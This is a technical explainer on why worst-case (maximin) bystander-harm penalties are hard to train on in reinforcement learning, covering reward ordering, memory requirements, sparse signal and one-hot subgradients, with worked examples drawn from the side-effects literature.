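# Why worst-case harm penalties are hard to train on in reinforcement learning

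## What is a worst-case harm penalty, and how would an agent learn from it?

A worst-case harm penalty is a term in a learning agent's objective that penalizes the agent for the harm it does to whichever bystander it harms most. A bystander is a person or another agent who is affected by the learner's actions but takes no part in the training, such as a pedestrian on a delivery robot's route. The more usual penalty is based on the total harm to all bystanders. The two formulas differ by a single symbol, but they behave very differently in training because of how reinforcement learning uses a number to change an agent's behaviour.

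### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, $s$, picks an action, $a$, and receives a numerical reward, $r$. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, written as the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, after which nothing more happens:

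$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1, a_1, r_2, \dots, s_T)$$

The return is the reward summed over the episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The value function gives the return that a policy collects on average when it starts from a given state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

There are two main ways to find a good policy. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as it can from then on. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus the best estimate in the next state, $s'$:

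$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the "tabular" form, each state-action pair has its own cell in a table, which works for a small maze but is infeasible for anything like a conversation.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training shifts $\theta$ so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely:

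$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the expected return. The return $G$ enters this formula as one number per episode, so whatever the designer wants the agent to care about has to pass through that number.

Harm that is left out of the reward has no effect on what the agent learns. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contains a short theorem showing this. Suppose two worlds have the same dynamics, the same reward for the agent and the same initial parameters, but differ in which outcomes count as harm to somebody else. An agent whose learning rule depends only on its own return will learn exactly the same behaviour in both.

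Experiments suggest that the resulting harm is common. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in gridworlds, small maps of squares on which agents move step by step. They did not instruct the assistants to get in a bystander's way. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence alongside a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated maps, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

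### Charging for harm: the sum or the largest

The obvious remedy is to put the harm into the reward. AI safety researchers know the general task as the side-effects problem. As Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe it, a designer has to specify both what the agent should do and everything it should leave alone: carry the box across the room, and don't break the vase on the way. A side-effect penalty subtracts a measure of damage, $d$, from the reward:

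$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - \lambda\, d(s')$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the damage matters relative to the task.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that a penalty for damage needs a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts consequences. Work by Krakovna and colleagues shows why the default matters. They first tried rewarding the agent simply for keeping future tasks achievable, but this gives it an incentive to take food away from a human who is eating it, because an eaten meal rules out every later task involving the meal. They fixed this by comparing against what would have happened under a default policy such as doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with inaction at the same step and penalises only changes for the worse.

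Suppose the designer has settled all that and can write down a harm $h_i$ for each of $K$ bystanders. The penalty still has to be a single number, and the two obvious candidates are

$$d_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_{\max} = \max_{i} h_i .$$

The second is the worst-case harm penalty, which scores the whole group by its worst-off agent. In an example from *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), in which a language model writes policies for groups of game-playing agents, eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each. The total of 1,400 looks good, but the group's worst-case score is −100.

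Economists usually write the same idea in terms of welfare. Let bystander $i$'s welfare be $u_i = c - h_i$, where $c$ is the welfare of someone unharmed. Then

$$\min_i u_i = \min_i\,(c - h_i) = c - \max_i h_i ,$$

so the policy that makes the largest harm as small as possible also makes the smallest welfare as large as possible. That is the maximin rule, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. The step depends on $c$ being the same for everybody. If one bystander falls from 10 to 6 while another falls from 2 to 1, the largest harm belongs to the first and the smallest welfare to the second, and the two rules protect different people.

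A sum of harms over people splits into a sum over time steps, so the designer can fold it into the ordinary reward and use any standard algorithm. The minimum over people does not split this way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2014) shows this with a small example. An agent can give two parties either (4,4) or (0,5), and wants to make the smaller of their two totals as large as possible. If the parties have already collected (3,3), the first option is better because it leaves a minimum of 7 rather than 3. If they have collected (5,0), the second is better because it leaves a minimum of 5 rather than 4. The state is the same in both cases but the right action differs, so the agent needs to remember what each party has received.

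### The "Be Considerate" rewards

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a penalty of this kind for reinforcement learning and avoided the memory problem with a simplification. Only one agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies and act only after the learner has finished, like students who use a shared kitchen after the robot has cooked in it. The learner can then affect these bystanders only through the state in which it leaves the world, and their value functions at that state measure how well they can expect to do.

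The learner therefore receives its own reward at every step and one extra term at the end. With bystanders numbered 1 to $K$, and $\alpha_0$ for the weight on the agent's own reward, the worst-off version is

$$r_{\min}(s,a,s') = \alpha_0\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_i \alpha_i \bar V_i(s') \quad \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal,}$$

and just $\alpha_0\, r(s,a,s')$ otherwise. $\bar V_i(s')$ is bystander $i$'s expected future return from the final state, averaged over the learner's uncertainty about what $i$ wants. (In the original the minimum formally runs over the acting agent's own future as well.) Alamdari and colleagues also defined a version that adds up the bystanders' returns, a version that takes the worst case over possible value functions, and a version that penalises only declines from the starting state.

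The $\alpha_i$ are "caring coefficients", and in the summed versions they work as exchange rates. One experiment put two agents in a crafting world with a single key. A learner that ignored the other agent scored −24 and left the other agent stranded with −123. Returning the key lowered the learner's score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90, so the learner's best policy changed once the coefficient passed 1/90. Above a coefficient of 1, the learner's best policy was to let the other agent use the key first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other agent's by 8.

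The same coefficients can have the wrong effect inside a minimum. When returns are negative, a larger coefficient makes a bystander's product more negative, so the minimum is more likely to select that bystander, as the designer intended. When returns are positive, the effect reverses. If two bystanders each expect a return of 10 and have coefficients of 1 and 2, their products are 10 and 20, and the minimum selects the one the designer cares about less. A coefficient of zero is worse, because the smallest product is then always zero and the term never changes. The gridworlds in the paper subtract a point per step, which keeps returns negative, so the problem doesn't appear there. A penalty on harms, $\max_i \alpha_i h_i$ with no harm below zero, does not have this problem. Differences in scale are harder to remove. Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation that agents may gain rewards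 on very different scales, and under a worst-case rule a bystander whose rewards are on a large enough scale will nearly always be the worst-off.

An agent that faces a bad final term can also try to avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step gives a negative reward, and some policy can always reach an end. Under these conditions, running forever would give an infinitely negative total reward. Their proof is for the averaged reward, but it only requires the final term to be finite, so it also applies to the minimum.

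### What was actually trained

*Be Considerate* used only tabular Q-learning in small deterministic gridworlds, with a learning rate of 1 and ten repetitions of each experiment. When the final term depended on the bystanders' value functions, the experimenters trained the bystanders first and gave the resulting value functions to the learner. Assuming that a learner would have this information is a large assumption. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) had tried to avoid it by estimating another agent's prospects from the rewards the learner would get in that agent's position, which works only if the two have similar goals.

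The experiments show that considering others helps when the values are right. In the conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), a robot cook that considered the next user's allergy spent two extra steps disinfecting the kitchen. A robot that planned only for itself as the next user spent one step on ordinary cleaning, and the allergic user could not cook.

But nobody on the project reports training $r_{\min}$. The 2021 appendix lists every run, and none uses the worst-off-agent reward. A workshop paper from the same year, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues), mentions the idea in an appendix without a formula. The conference version mentions it in one sentence. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes it again, alongside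 a softer scheme that gives larger coefficients to agents with lower expected returns, but adds no experiments.

A closely related reward has been used to train an agent in a gridworld where six other agents take turns playing with a doll and the learner decides where to leave it. When the reward was based on average return, the learner left the doll near the majority. It minimised the distance to the farthest agent when the reward was based on the worst case over value functions. Since each value function belonged to one agent, this second reward was in effect the worst-off rule with equal coefficients, and it produced the desired behaviour.

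It is weak evidence about training, however. The bystanders' values were known in advance, so the minimum was a fixed number attached to each final state, and Q-learning could treat it like any other reward. The learner never had to estimate from noisy episodes who was worst off, and no neural network had to use the same parameters for several bystanders. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* is a more recent attempt to raise the smallest return in a group, but the worst-off are players in the game rather than bystanders. It also works by rewriting the instructions to a language model, without gradients, so it doesn't show how a worst-case penalty behaves under policy gradients either.

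### A running example

A very small problem is enough to study a worst-case harm penalty. Roijers and colleagues, adapting a 1982 example by White, describe an environment with one state and three actions, whose values on two objectives are (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). Let the objectives represent two bystanders, A and B, each of whom suffers harm equal to 3 minus the value on their objective. Each episode lasts one step, and the agent's own reward is the same for every action, so only the harms matter.

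| Action | Harm to A | Harm to B |
|---|---|---|
| Spare A | 0 | 3 |
| Spare B | 3 | 0 |
| Split | 2 | 2 |

A policy here is just three probabilities that add up to 1.

Training an agent on the larger of the two harms can go wrong in several ways, in this problem or in a bigger one. The designer has to choose whether to average each bystander's harm over episodes and then take the largest average, or take the largest harm in each episode and then average those, and the two methods can favour different policies. Each update may use only one bystander's harm, and noise can make it the wrong bystander. An update that helps one bystander can make another the worst-off, so training can swing back and forth. If no policy can help the worst-off bystander, the penalty may stop giving any training signal while others suffer harm that the agent could have avoided. Smoother substitutes for the maximum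 bring the other bystanders back into the update, but they change the objective. A large neural network can also learn to limit harm to the worst-off bystanders in its training data but fail to do so in new cases.

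## Is the agent trained on the worst average harm or the average worst harm?

To get one number out of many bystanders' harms, a designer has to add up harm over the steps of an episode, average it over episodes, and take the largest figure among the bystanders. Adding and averaging give the same answer in either order, but taking the largest figure earlier or later can change which policy is best and how hard that policy is to learn.

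### Three objectives and their order

Let $h_{i,t}$ be the harm to bystander $i$ at step $t$, and let $h_i = \sum_t h_{i,t}$ be that bystander's harm over a whole episode. The expected total harm is then $H_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i]$. The agent could minimise any of these:

| Objective | Formula | When the designer picks the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Worst average harm | $\max_i \mathbb{E}[h_i]$ | After averaging over episodes |
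| Average worst harm | $\mathbb{E}[\max_i h_i]$ | At the end of each episode |
| Stepwise worst harm | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \max_i h_{i,t}]$ | At every step |

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same options for any non-linear way of combining several rewards. In the order of the table, it calls them scalarised expected returns, expected scalarised returns and returns of scalarised rewards.

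For any policy, each objective is at most as large as the next:

$$\max_i H_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i h_i\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \max_i h_{i,t}\Big]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because bystander $i$'s harm in any episode is at most the largest harm in that episode. Averaging over episodes gives $H_i \le \mathbb{E}[\max_j h_j]$ for every bystander, including the one with the largest $H_i$. For the right-hand inequality, bystander $i$'s harm at any step is at most the largest harm at that step. Adding over steps gives $h_i \le \sum_t \max_j h_{j,t}$ for every $i$, and averaging over episodes finishes the proof.

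If no harm is negative, the gap also has a limit. The stepwise worst harm can't exceed the total harm to all bystanders, and the total can't exceed $K$ times the worst average harm. The objectives therefore differ by at most a factor of two when there are two bystanders, but with a thousand bystanders the limit is too loose to be very useful.

The running example shows that the two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between Spare A and Spare B. Each bystander suffers a harm of 3 in half of the episodes, so the average harm is 1.5 for each of them, and this is also the worst average harm. But in every episode one of them suffers 3, so the average worst harm is 3. Split gives 2 on both measures. Minimising the worst average harm therefore favours the coin toss, while minimising the average worst harm favours Split.

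Episodes there last one step, so the stepwise worst harm equals the average worst harm. If the agent makes the same choice twice per episode, all three objectives can come apart:

| Policy over two steps | Worst average harm | Average worst harm | Stepwise worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare A, then Spare B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Toss one coin and spare the same bystander twice | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a new coin at each step | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
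| Split twice | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The right objective depends on how harm builds up. Mertens and colleagues describe a company whose three workers rotate among three toxic tasks. A very high dose in one day can injure a worker immediately, which is a reason to score every step. The total dose over a month, which is one episode in their model, can do separate damage. Chronic damage depends on the average dose over a much longer period. They argue that a responsible employer has to watch all three at once, and that existing methods each handle only one. The second claim is slightly too pessimistic, because *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that combines a non-linear score for each episode with a non-linear function of the averages.

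Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer who wants to guarantee fair treatment must apply the welfare function to expected returns, which corresponds to the worst average harm. The ordering above weakens this argument, because the average worst harm is an upper limit on the worst average harm. An agent that lowers the average worst harm therefore also lowers the limit on everyone's average harm. It can still do worse than an agent trained directly on the worst average harm. In the one-step example, it reaches a worst average harm of 2 when 1.5 was available.

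### Worst average harm: no Bellman equation, and sometimes a coin toss

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state is the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The Q-learning update in the previous section is a sampled version of this equation, which lets an agent judge an action locally. A better choice in one state improves the total, whatever the policy does elsewhere.

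This doesn't hold for the worst average harm. Suppose a policy always chooses Spare B, so that A's average harm is 3. Moving some probability to Spare A lowers the worst average harm. But if the policy already chooses Spare A almost all the time, moving the remaining probability to Spare A raises the worst average harm. Whether the same action in the same state helps therefore depends on the rest of the policy, even though the environment hasn't changed. As Kim and colleagues put it, an action's contribution depends on the policy's overall vector of expected returns, so the policy can't be improved one state at a time.

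In the one-step example, no choice of reward can get around the problem. Whatever rewards the designer attaches to the three actions, the value of a 50/50 mix of Spare A and Spare B is halfway between the values of the two actions, so it can't be higher than both. But the mix has a worst average harm of 1.5, which is better than the 3 for either action alone.

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if such a reward ranks all policies in the same order as an objective over several expected returns, then a fixed weighted sum of the individual rewards also produces that order. No weighted sum does this for maximin unless one of the individual returns is the lowest under every policy. The worst average harm therefore reduces to an ordinary reward only if the same bystander is the worst-off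 whatever the agent does, in which case the designer could have penalised that bystander's harm from the start.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. A weaker standard would require only that the reward make the right policy optimal, and they agree that such a reward exists for any policy that takes one definite action in each state. They use the stronger standard because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to rank mediocre policies correctly too. The weaker standard also doesn't help with the running example, because the best policy there is a coin toss.

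*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. If the designer weights A and B equally, the weighted harms are 1.5 for Spare A, 1.5 for Spare B and 2 for Split. The weights are correct, and the lowest weighted harm, 1.5, is the correct answer to the original problem. But Spare A and Spare B tie, so an agent that picks the best action in each state may settle on Spare A and harm B by 3 every time, which is worse than Split. The paper's remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. With a small bonus (a coefficient of 0.1, for example), the agent chooses Spare A and Spare B with equal probability and Split only about 0.3% of the time. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bonus for the same reason.

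Scores other than the minimum can also require randomising. Kim and colleagues give a two-step problem in which the score is the product of two returns. Either of the outer actions gives a product of 9 and the middle action gives 16, but an even mix of the outer actions has *expected* returns whose product is 25. Randomising can also replace memory. Park and colleagues rely on an earlier result that, for discounted expected returns, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as it may randomise. In longer episodes, an agent that knows which step it is on can sometimes alternate between actions instead of randomising, as in the first row of the two-step table.

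If the environment is small and fully known, the designer can avoid the Bellman equation altogether. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each bystander's expected harm is then a weighted sum,

$$H_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,h_i(s,a),$$

and the task is to choose visit counts that minimise a ceiling $c$, subject to $H_i \le c$ for every bystander and to the constraint that the environment's dynamics allow those counts. That is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In the one-step example the visit counts are simply the three probabilities, and the answer is $c = 1.5$. An agent that has to learn by trial and error doesn't know $h_i(s,a)$ or the dynamics, so it has to find another way, usually by learning how much weight to put on each bystander.

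### Average worst harm: an ordinary reward that needs a memory

The average worst harm is much closer to what reinforcement learning was built for. It is an expectation of one number per episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\max_i h_i\big] = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\max_i h_i(\tau)$$

The average worst harm depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through $P_\theta(\tau)$, the probability of each episode, because the largest harm within a given episode is a constant. So if the policy's action probabilities vary smoothly with $\theta$, the average worst harm does too, and the policy gradient formula applies with the return $G$ set to $-\max_i h_i$. The worst average harm is a maximum over averages that themselves depend on $\theta$, so it has a kink wherever two bystanders tie for the largest average. If the agent chooses Spare A with probability $x$ and Spare B otherwise, the worst average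 harm is $3\max(x, 1-x)$, which has its kink at the solution, $x = 1/2$, while the average worst harm is 3 for every $x$.

The memory problem from the previous section also arises here, because the right action can depend on what each party has received so far. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that the Bellman equation no longer holds, because a non-linear function doesn't distribute over the sum of immediate and future returns.

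*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which forgetting past rewards halves an agent's average score. One of two parties, chosen at random with equal probability, first receives 4 units of welfare. The agent then gives 4 units to either party, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers who received the first gift always scores 4. An agent that sees only the current state gives to the same party again half of the time, scores 0 in those episodes, and averages 2. Randomising doesn't help it, and neither does switching from Q-learning to policy gradients, because the gradient, though correct, leads only to the best memoryless policy.

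The standard fix is to add each bystander's accumulated harm to the state. Kim and colleagues show how to turn the episode's score into step-by-step rewards. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the harm to bystander $i$ before step $t$. With no discounting, the agent receives

$$\tilde r_t = -\Big[\max_i\,(c_{i,t} + h_{i,t}) - \max_i c_{i,t}\Big],$$

which is minus the amount by which the step raised the largest running total. Added over the episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $-\max_i h_i$. In the two-step example, choosing Split twice gives rewards of −2 and −2. Choosing Spare A and then Spare B gives −3 and 0, because A's total only catches up with B's. With the running totals in the state, the problem has an ordinary Bellman equation, and the agent never needs to toss a coin.

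Skalse and Abate's results are consistent with this because they hold the set of states fixed when they ask whether a reward exists. They prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce a curved function of a single return across all possible episodes. The exception is a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible history. Adding running totals to the state provides the relevant history without requiring the designer to map out the whole tree.

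Recording everyone's total harm makes the state larger. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) count the cells in a grid that records these totals. The number of possible totals per person grows in proportion to time, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of people. If harm per step is between 0 and 1 and the agent records it to the nearest tenth, 100 steps require 1,000 possible totals per bystander, and five bystanders require $10^{15}$ cells. A neural network has to generalise across all of these cells, even though it doesn't fill them in one by one. Kumar and Yeoh shrink the old total by a constant factor at each step before adding the new amount. With a factor of 0.9, 100 possible totals per person are enough for episodes of any length. In their experiments, an agent learned fair policies with this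 method but failed with full totals as episodes grew longer. However, the shrinking changes the objective because old harm fades, and five bystanders still need $10^{10}$ cells.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with running totals in its state has to keep observing harms after training. A robot on a pavement usually can't do this, even if its training simulator reported every bystander's harm. They suggest training a model to predict the harms, but an agent that learned with true totals may act badly on predicted ones. Their second example also has a safe option that gives each party 3. An agent that can see the gifts should turn it down because it can get 4, but one that can't see them should take it because the alternative is an average of 2. So a designer who expects harms to be unobservable after training should train the agent on predictions from the beginning.

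The agent doesn't need to remember the running totals if they are the same every time it reaches a given state, as can happen in a deterministic environment, or if all the harm arrives at the final step. A similar problem arises when the maximum is taken over time instead of over people. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) studies an agent that minimises the largest penalty at any single moment, and the usual Bellman equation fails for this agent unless the state includes more information.

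The stepwise worst harm avoids all of this, because the reward $-\max_i h_{i,t}$ depends only on the current step and any standard algorithm can use it. But it can keep one person worse off indefinitely. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice gets 0.2 from a cake and 0.5 from a doughnut, and Bob gets 0.3 and 0.5. Each day one of them gets the doughnut and the other gets the cake. The smaller benefit is 0.3 if Alice gets the doughnut and 0.2 if Bob does, so an agent that considers one step at a time gives the doughnut to Alice every day. After 100 days she has 50 and he has 30. If Alice got the doughnut on only 60 of those days, both would have 38.

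Scoring only at the end of the episode has the opposite weakness, because it can miss harm that happens along the way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One country can receive its whole share in the first two months, or both can receive 10,000 a month. The final totals are identical, but in the first case the other country waits two months without protection. The paper proposes scoring at chosen intervals, which falls between the stepwise and end-of-episode objectives.

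### Where the "Be Considerate" reward fits

The worst-off reward in *Be Considerate* belongs mostly with the average worst harm, and it needs no running totals because it arrives only at the end. But its minimum is over the bystanders' *expected* returns. If $s_T$ is the final state and all coefficients are equal, the equivalent objective in terms of harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_T}\Big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[\,h_i \mid s_T\,]\Big],$$

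which lies between the worst average harm and the average worst harm. The two can differ from it depending on when chance intervenes.

Suppose the learner tosses a coin while it is still acting and, depending on the result, leaves the kitchen in a state that will harm either A or B by 3. The final state settles who suffers, so the penalty is 3. Now suppose it instead leaves the kitchen in a state where a later accident is equally likely to harm A or B by 3. The bystanders face the same chances as before, but each now has an expected harm of 1.5 given the final state, so the penalty is 1.5. The learner therefore prefers this to a certain harm of 2 for both.

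Alamdari and colleagues gave only a weighted sum of rewards for the case where the bystanders act at the same time as the learner. A designer who wanted a version based on the worst-off bystander would have to choose among the objectives above and, for the average worst harm, add the memory that objective requires.

### When the minimum gives no signal

An objective can be an ordinary reward and still be hard to learn from. Park and colleagues tested this in Four-Room, a maze in which an agent collects items within a time limit. They placed one Type 1 item near one exit and clustered three Type 2 items near another. Each type is a separate objective, and each item is worth 1. The measure of success is the smaller of the two average returns.

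They compared three methods. The first uses deep Q-learning, which has a neural network instead of the table, to maximize the average of the two rewards. The second, Q-learning on the minimum, estimates a return for each type and picks the action whose smaller estimate is highest. The third, their own, learns weights for the objectives.

| Method | Type 1 (out of 1) | Type 2 (out of 3) | Smaller return |
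|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Averaged reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.96 |

So the agent trained to raise the minimum ended up with the lowest minimum. The two objectives barely conflict here, because an agent can do as well as possible on both by collecting all four items, so the differences come from learning. Park and colleagues' explanation is that the estimates start at zero and the minimum stays at zero until the agent has collected both types, which rarely happens early in training. Finding a Type 2 item by itself doesn't raise the minimum, so training does little to reinforce the actions that led to it.

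A lack of memory probably also hurt the agent, because Q-learning on the minimum compares only future returns and ignores what the agent has already collected. Once the agent has picked up the single Type 1 item, its future Type 1 return is zero whatever it does. With accurate estimates, the minimum is then zero for every action, so the agent has no incentive to collect the remaining Type 2 items. That would fit the 0.60 out of 3. The Four-Room result is good evidence that a minimum can give an agent too little signal, but it doesn't separate that effect from the lack of memory.

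The two simpler methods ranked in the opposite order in the other two environments that Park and colleagues tried. One was a simulated junction with four times as much traffic from the north and south as from the east and west, and rewards proportional to the negative of the waiting time on each of the four roads. The other was a conservation problem with rewards for the current numbers of sea otters and their prey.

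| Smallest return | Averaged reward | Q-learning on the minimum | Park and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Traffic junction | −2397 | −1837 | −1455 |
| Species conservation | 4 | 22 | 27 |

At the junction, waiting time starts to build up almost at once, so the minimum changes with the agent's behaviour from the first episodes. Harm to bystanders is more like waiting time than like items in a maze, because the largest harm rises as soon as anyone is hurt, whereas the smallest welfare gain stays at zero until everyone has gained something. An agent with a worst-case harm penalty should therefore be able to start learning without first encountering a rare event.

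Training on the average worst harm leaves different harms unpenalized. If A has already suffered a harm of 5 in an episode, the agent can harm B by anything up to 5 without increasing the penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to leave B alone. Similarly, under the worst average harm, harming B adds no penalty as long as B's average stays below A's. The junction results hint at this problem. Compared with averaging, Q-learning on the minimum shortened the waits on the busy north and south roads and lengthened them on the east and west roads. Some of that was a fair trade, but Park and colleagues' own method did better on the worst road and far better on the others, so drivers on the quieter roads had been waiting longer than they needed to.

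## Why does the gradient come from a single bystander, and is it the right one?

A small change to a policy affects the worst average harm only through the bystander who is currently worst-off. The penalty's gradient is therefore the gradient of that bystander's average harm, and harm to everyone else does not affect the update. This is the right direction if the agent knows who is worst-off and nobody else is harmed nearly as much. But agents estimate harms from noisy samples, and good policies often leave several bystanders about equally harmed.

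### From K harms to one gradient

Let $f$ be any penalty that depends on the expected harms $H_1, \dots, H_K$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f(H_1,\dots,H_K) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial f}{\partial H_i}\,\nabla_\theta H_i .$$

Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, start from this formula to train a policy on a concave function of several expected returns. The partial derivatives act as bystander weights. For total harm they are equal and never change. For the maximum, the weight is 1 for the worst-off bystander, $i^*$, and 0 for everyone else, so

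$$\nabla_\theta \max_i H_i = \nabla_\theta H_{i^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[h_{i^*}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with one bystander's harm in place of the return, and training moves $\theta$ against this gradient to lower that harm. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same result from a family of welfare functions that weight users by their rank from worst-off to best-off. The weights (1, 0, …, 0), which count only the worst-off user, give maximin.

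The same one-hot pattern appears outside reinforcement learning. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on several kinds of input, such as video and audio, and adds a penalty for whichever input the network has learned least well. The penalty's gradient has weight $\lambda$ on that input and zero on the rest. The other inputs still improve because the main loss depends on all of them. But the agent's own reward may give no such help to a bystander with zero weight.

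### What happens at a tie

At the kink where several bystanders tie for the largest average harm, the maximum has no single gradient. It has a set of subgradients instead, made up of every mixture of the tied bystanders' gradients:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i \in \text{tied}} w_i \nabla_\theta H_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

(If the harms are not convex in $\theta$, this set is called the Clarke subdifferential, but the formula is the same.)

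Good policies often leave two or more bystanders tied for worst-off. Suppose A alone is worst-off and some small change to the policy would lower A's average harm. If the change is small enough, A remains the worst-off, so the worst average harm falls and the original policy wasn't the best one. So at the best policy, either at least two bystanders tie or no small change helps the worst-off bystander. The coin toss in the running example produces such a tie.

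When several bystanders tie for the worst average harm, following the gradient of just one of them can increase it. A small step $v$ changes bystander $i$'s harm by about $\nabla H_i \cdot v$, and the worst average harm changes by the largest of these amounts among the tied bystanders. The steepest safe direction is the step of length 1 that makes this largest change as negative as possible.

That direction is opposite to $g^*$, the shortest vector in the set of mixtures. For any unit step $v$ and any mixture $g$, the largest change in average harm among the tied bystanders is at least the weighted average $g \cdot v$, which is at least $-\lVert g \rVert$. Setting $g = g^*$ shows that no unit step can lower the worst average harm faster than $\lVert g^* \rVert$. The step $-g^*/\lVert g^* \rVert$ reaches this limit because the shortest vector in a convex set satisfies $\nabla H_i \cdot g^*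 \ge \lVert g^* \rVert^2$ for every tied bystander $i$.

The running example shows how much this matters. Let the policy have one parameter per action and turn the parameters into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. If all three actions have probability 1/3, A and B tie with an average harm of 5/3. Their gradients with respect to the parameters for Spare A, Spare B and Split are

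$$\nabla H_A = \tfrac{1}{9}(-5,\,4,\,1), \qquad \nabla H_B = \tfrac{1}{9}(4,\,-5,\,1),$$

and the shortest mixture is halfway between them, $\tfrac{1}{18}(-1,-1,2)$. The table gives the rates at which the harms change for a small step in each direction.

| Step against | Change in A's harm | Change in B's harm | Change in worst average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gradient | −0.72 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
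| B's gradient | +0.67 | −0.72 | +0.67 |
| Shortest mixture | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Helping A alone raises the worst average harm almost as fast as it lowers A's own. The shortest mixture makes Split less likely and the other two actions more likely, which moves the policy towards the coin toss. At the coin toss, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the shortest mixture is zero and no safe direction is left. Each bystander's gradient still has a length of 1.06 there, compared with 0.72 at the starting policy, so an agent that follows one bystander at a time can't tell from the gradient's length that it has reached the coin toss.

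The shortest mixture takes more computation because it requires a separate gradient for each tied bystander, and with a neural network each of these usually needs its own backward pass. The agent also has to identify which bystanders are tied. Sampled harms are rarely exactly equal, so in practice the designer has to choose a tolerance within which bystanders count as tied.

### The data that the update leaves out

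A batch of $n$ episodes can give $nK$ harm measurements, one for each bystander in each episode. The one-hot update computes its direction from only $n$ of them. It uses the measurements for the other $K-1$ bystanders only to establish that someone else is worse off.

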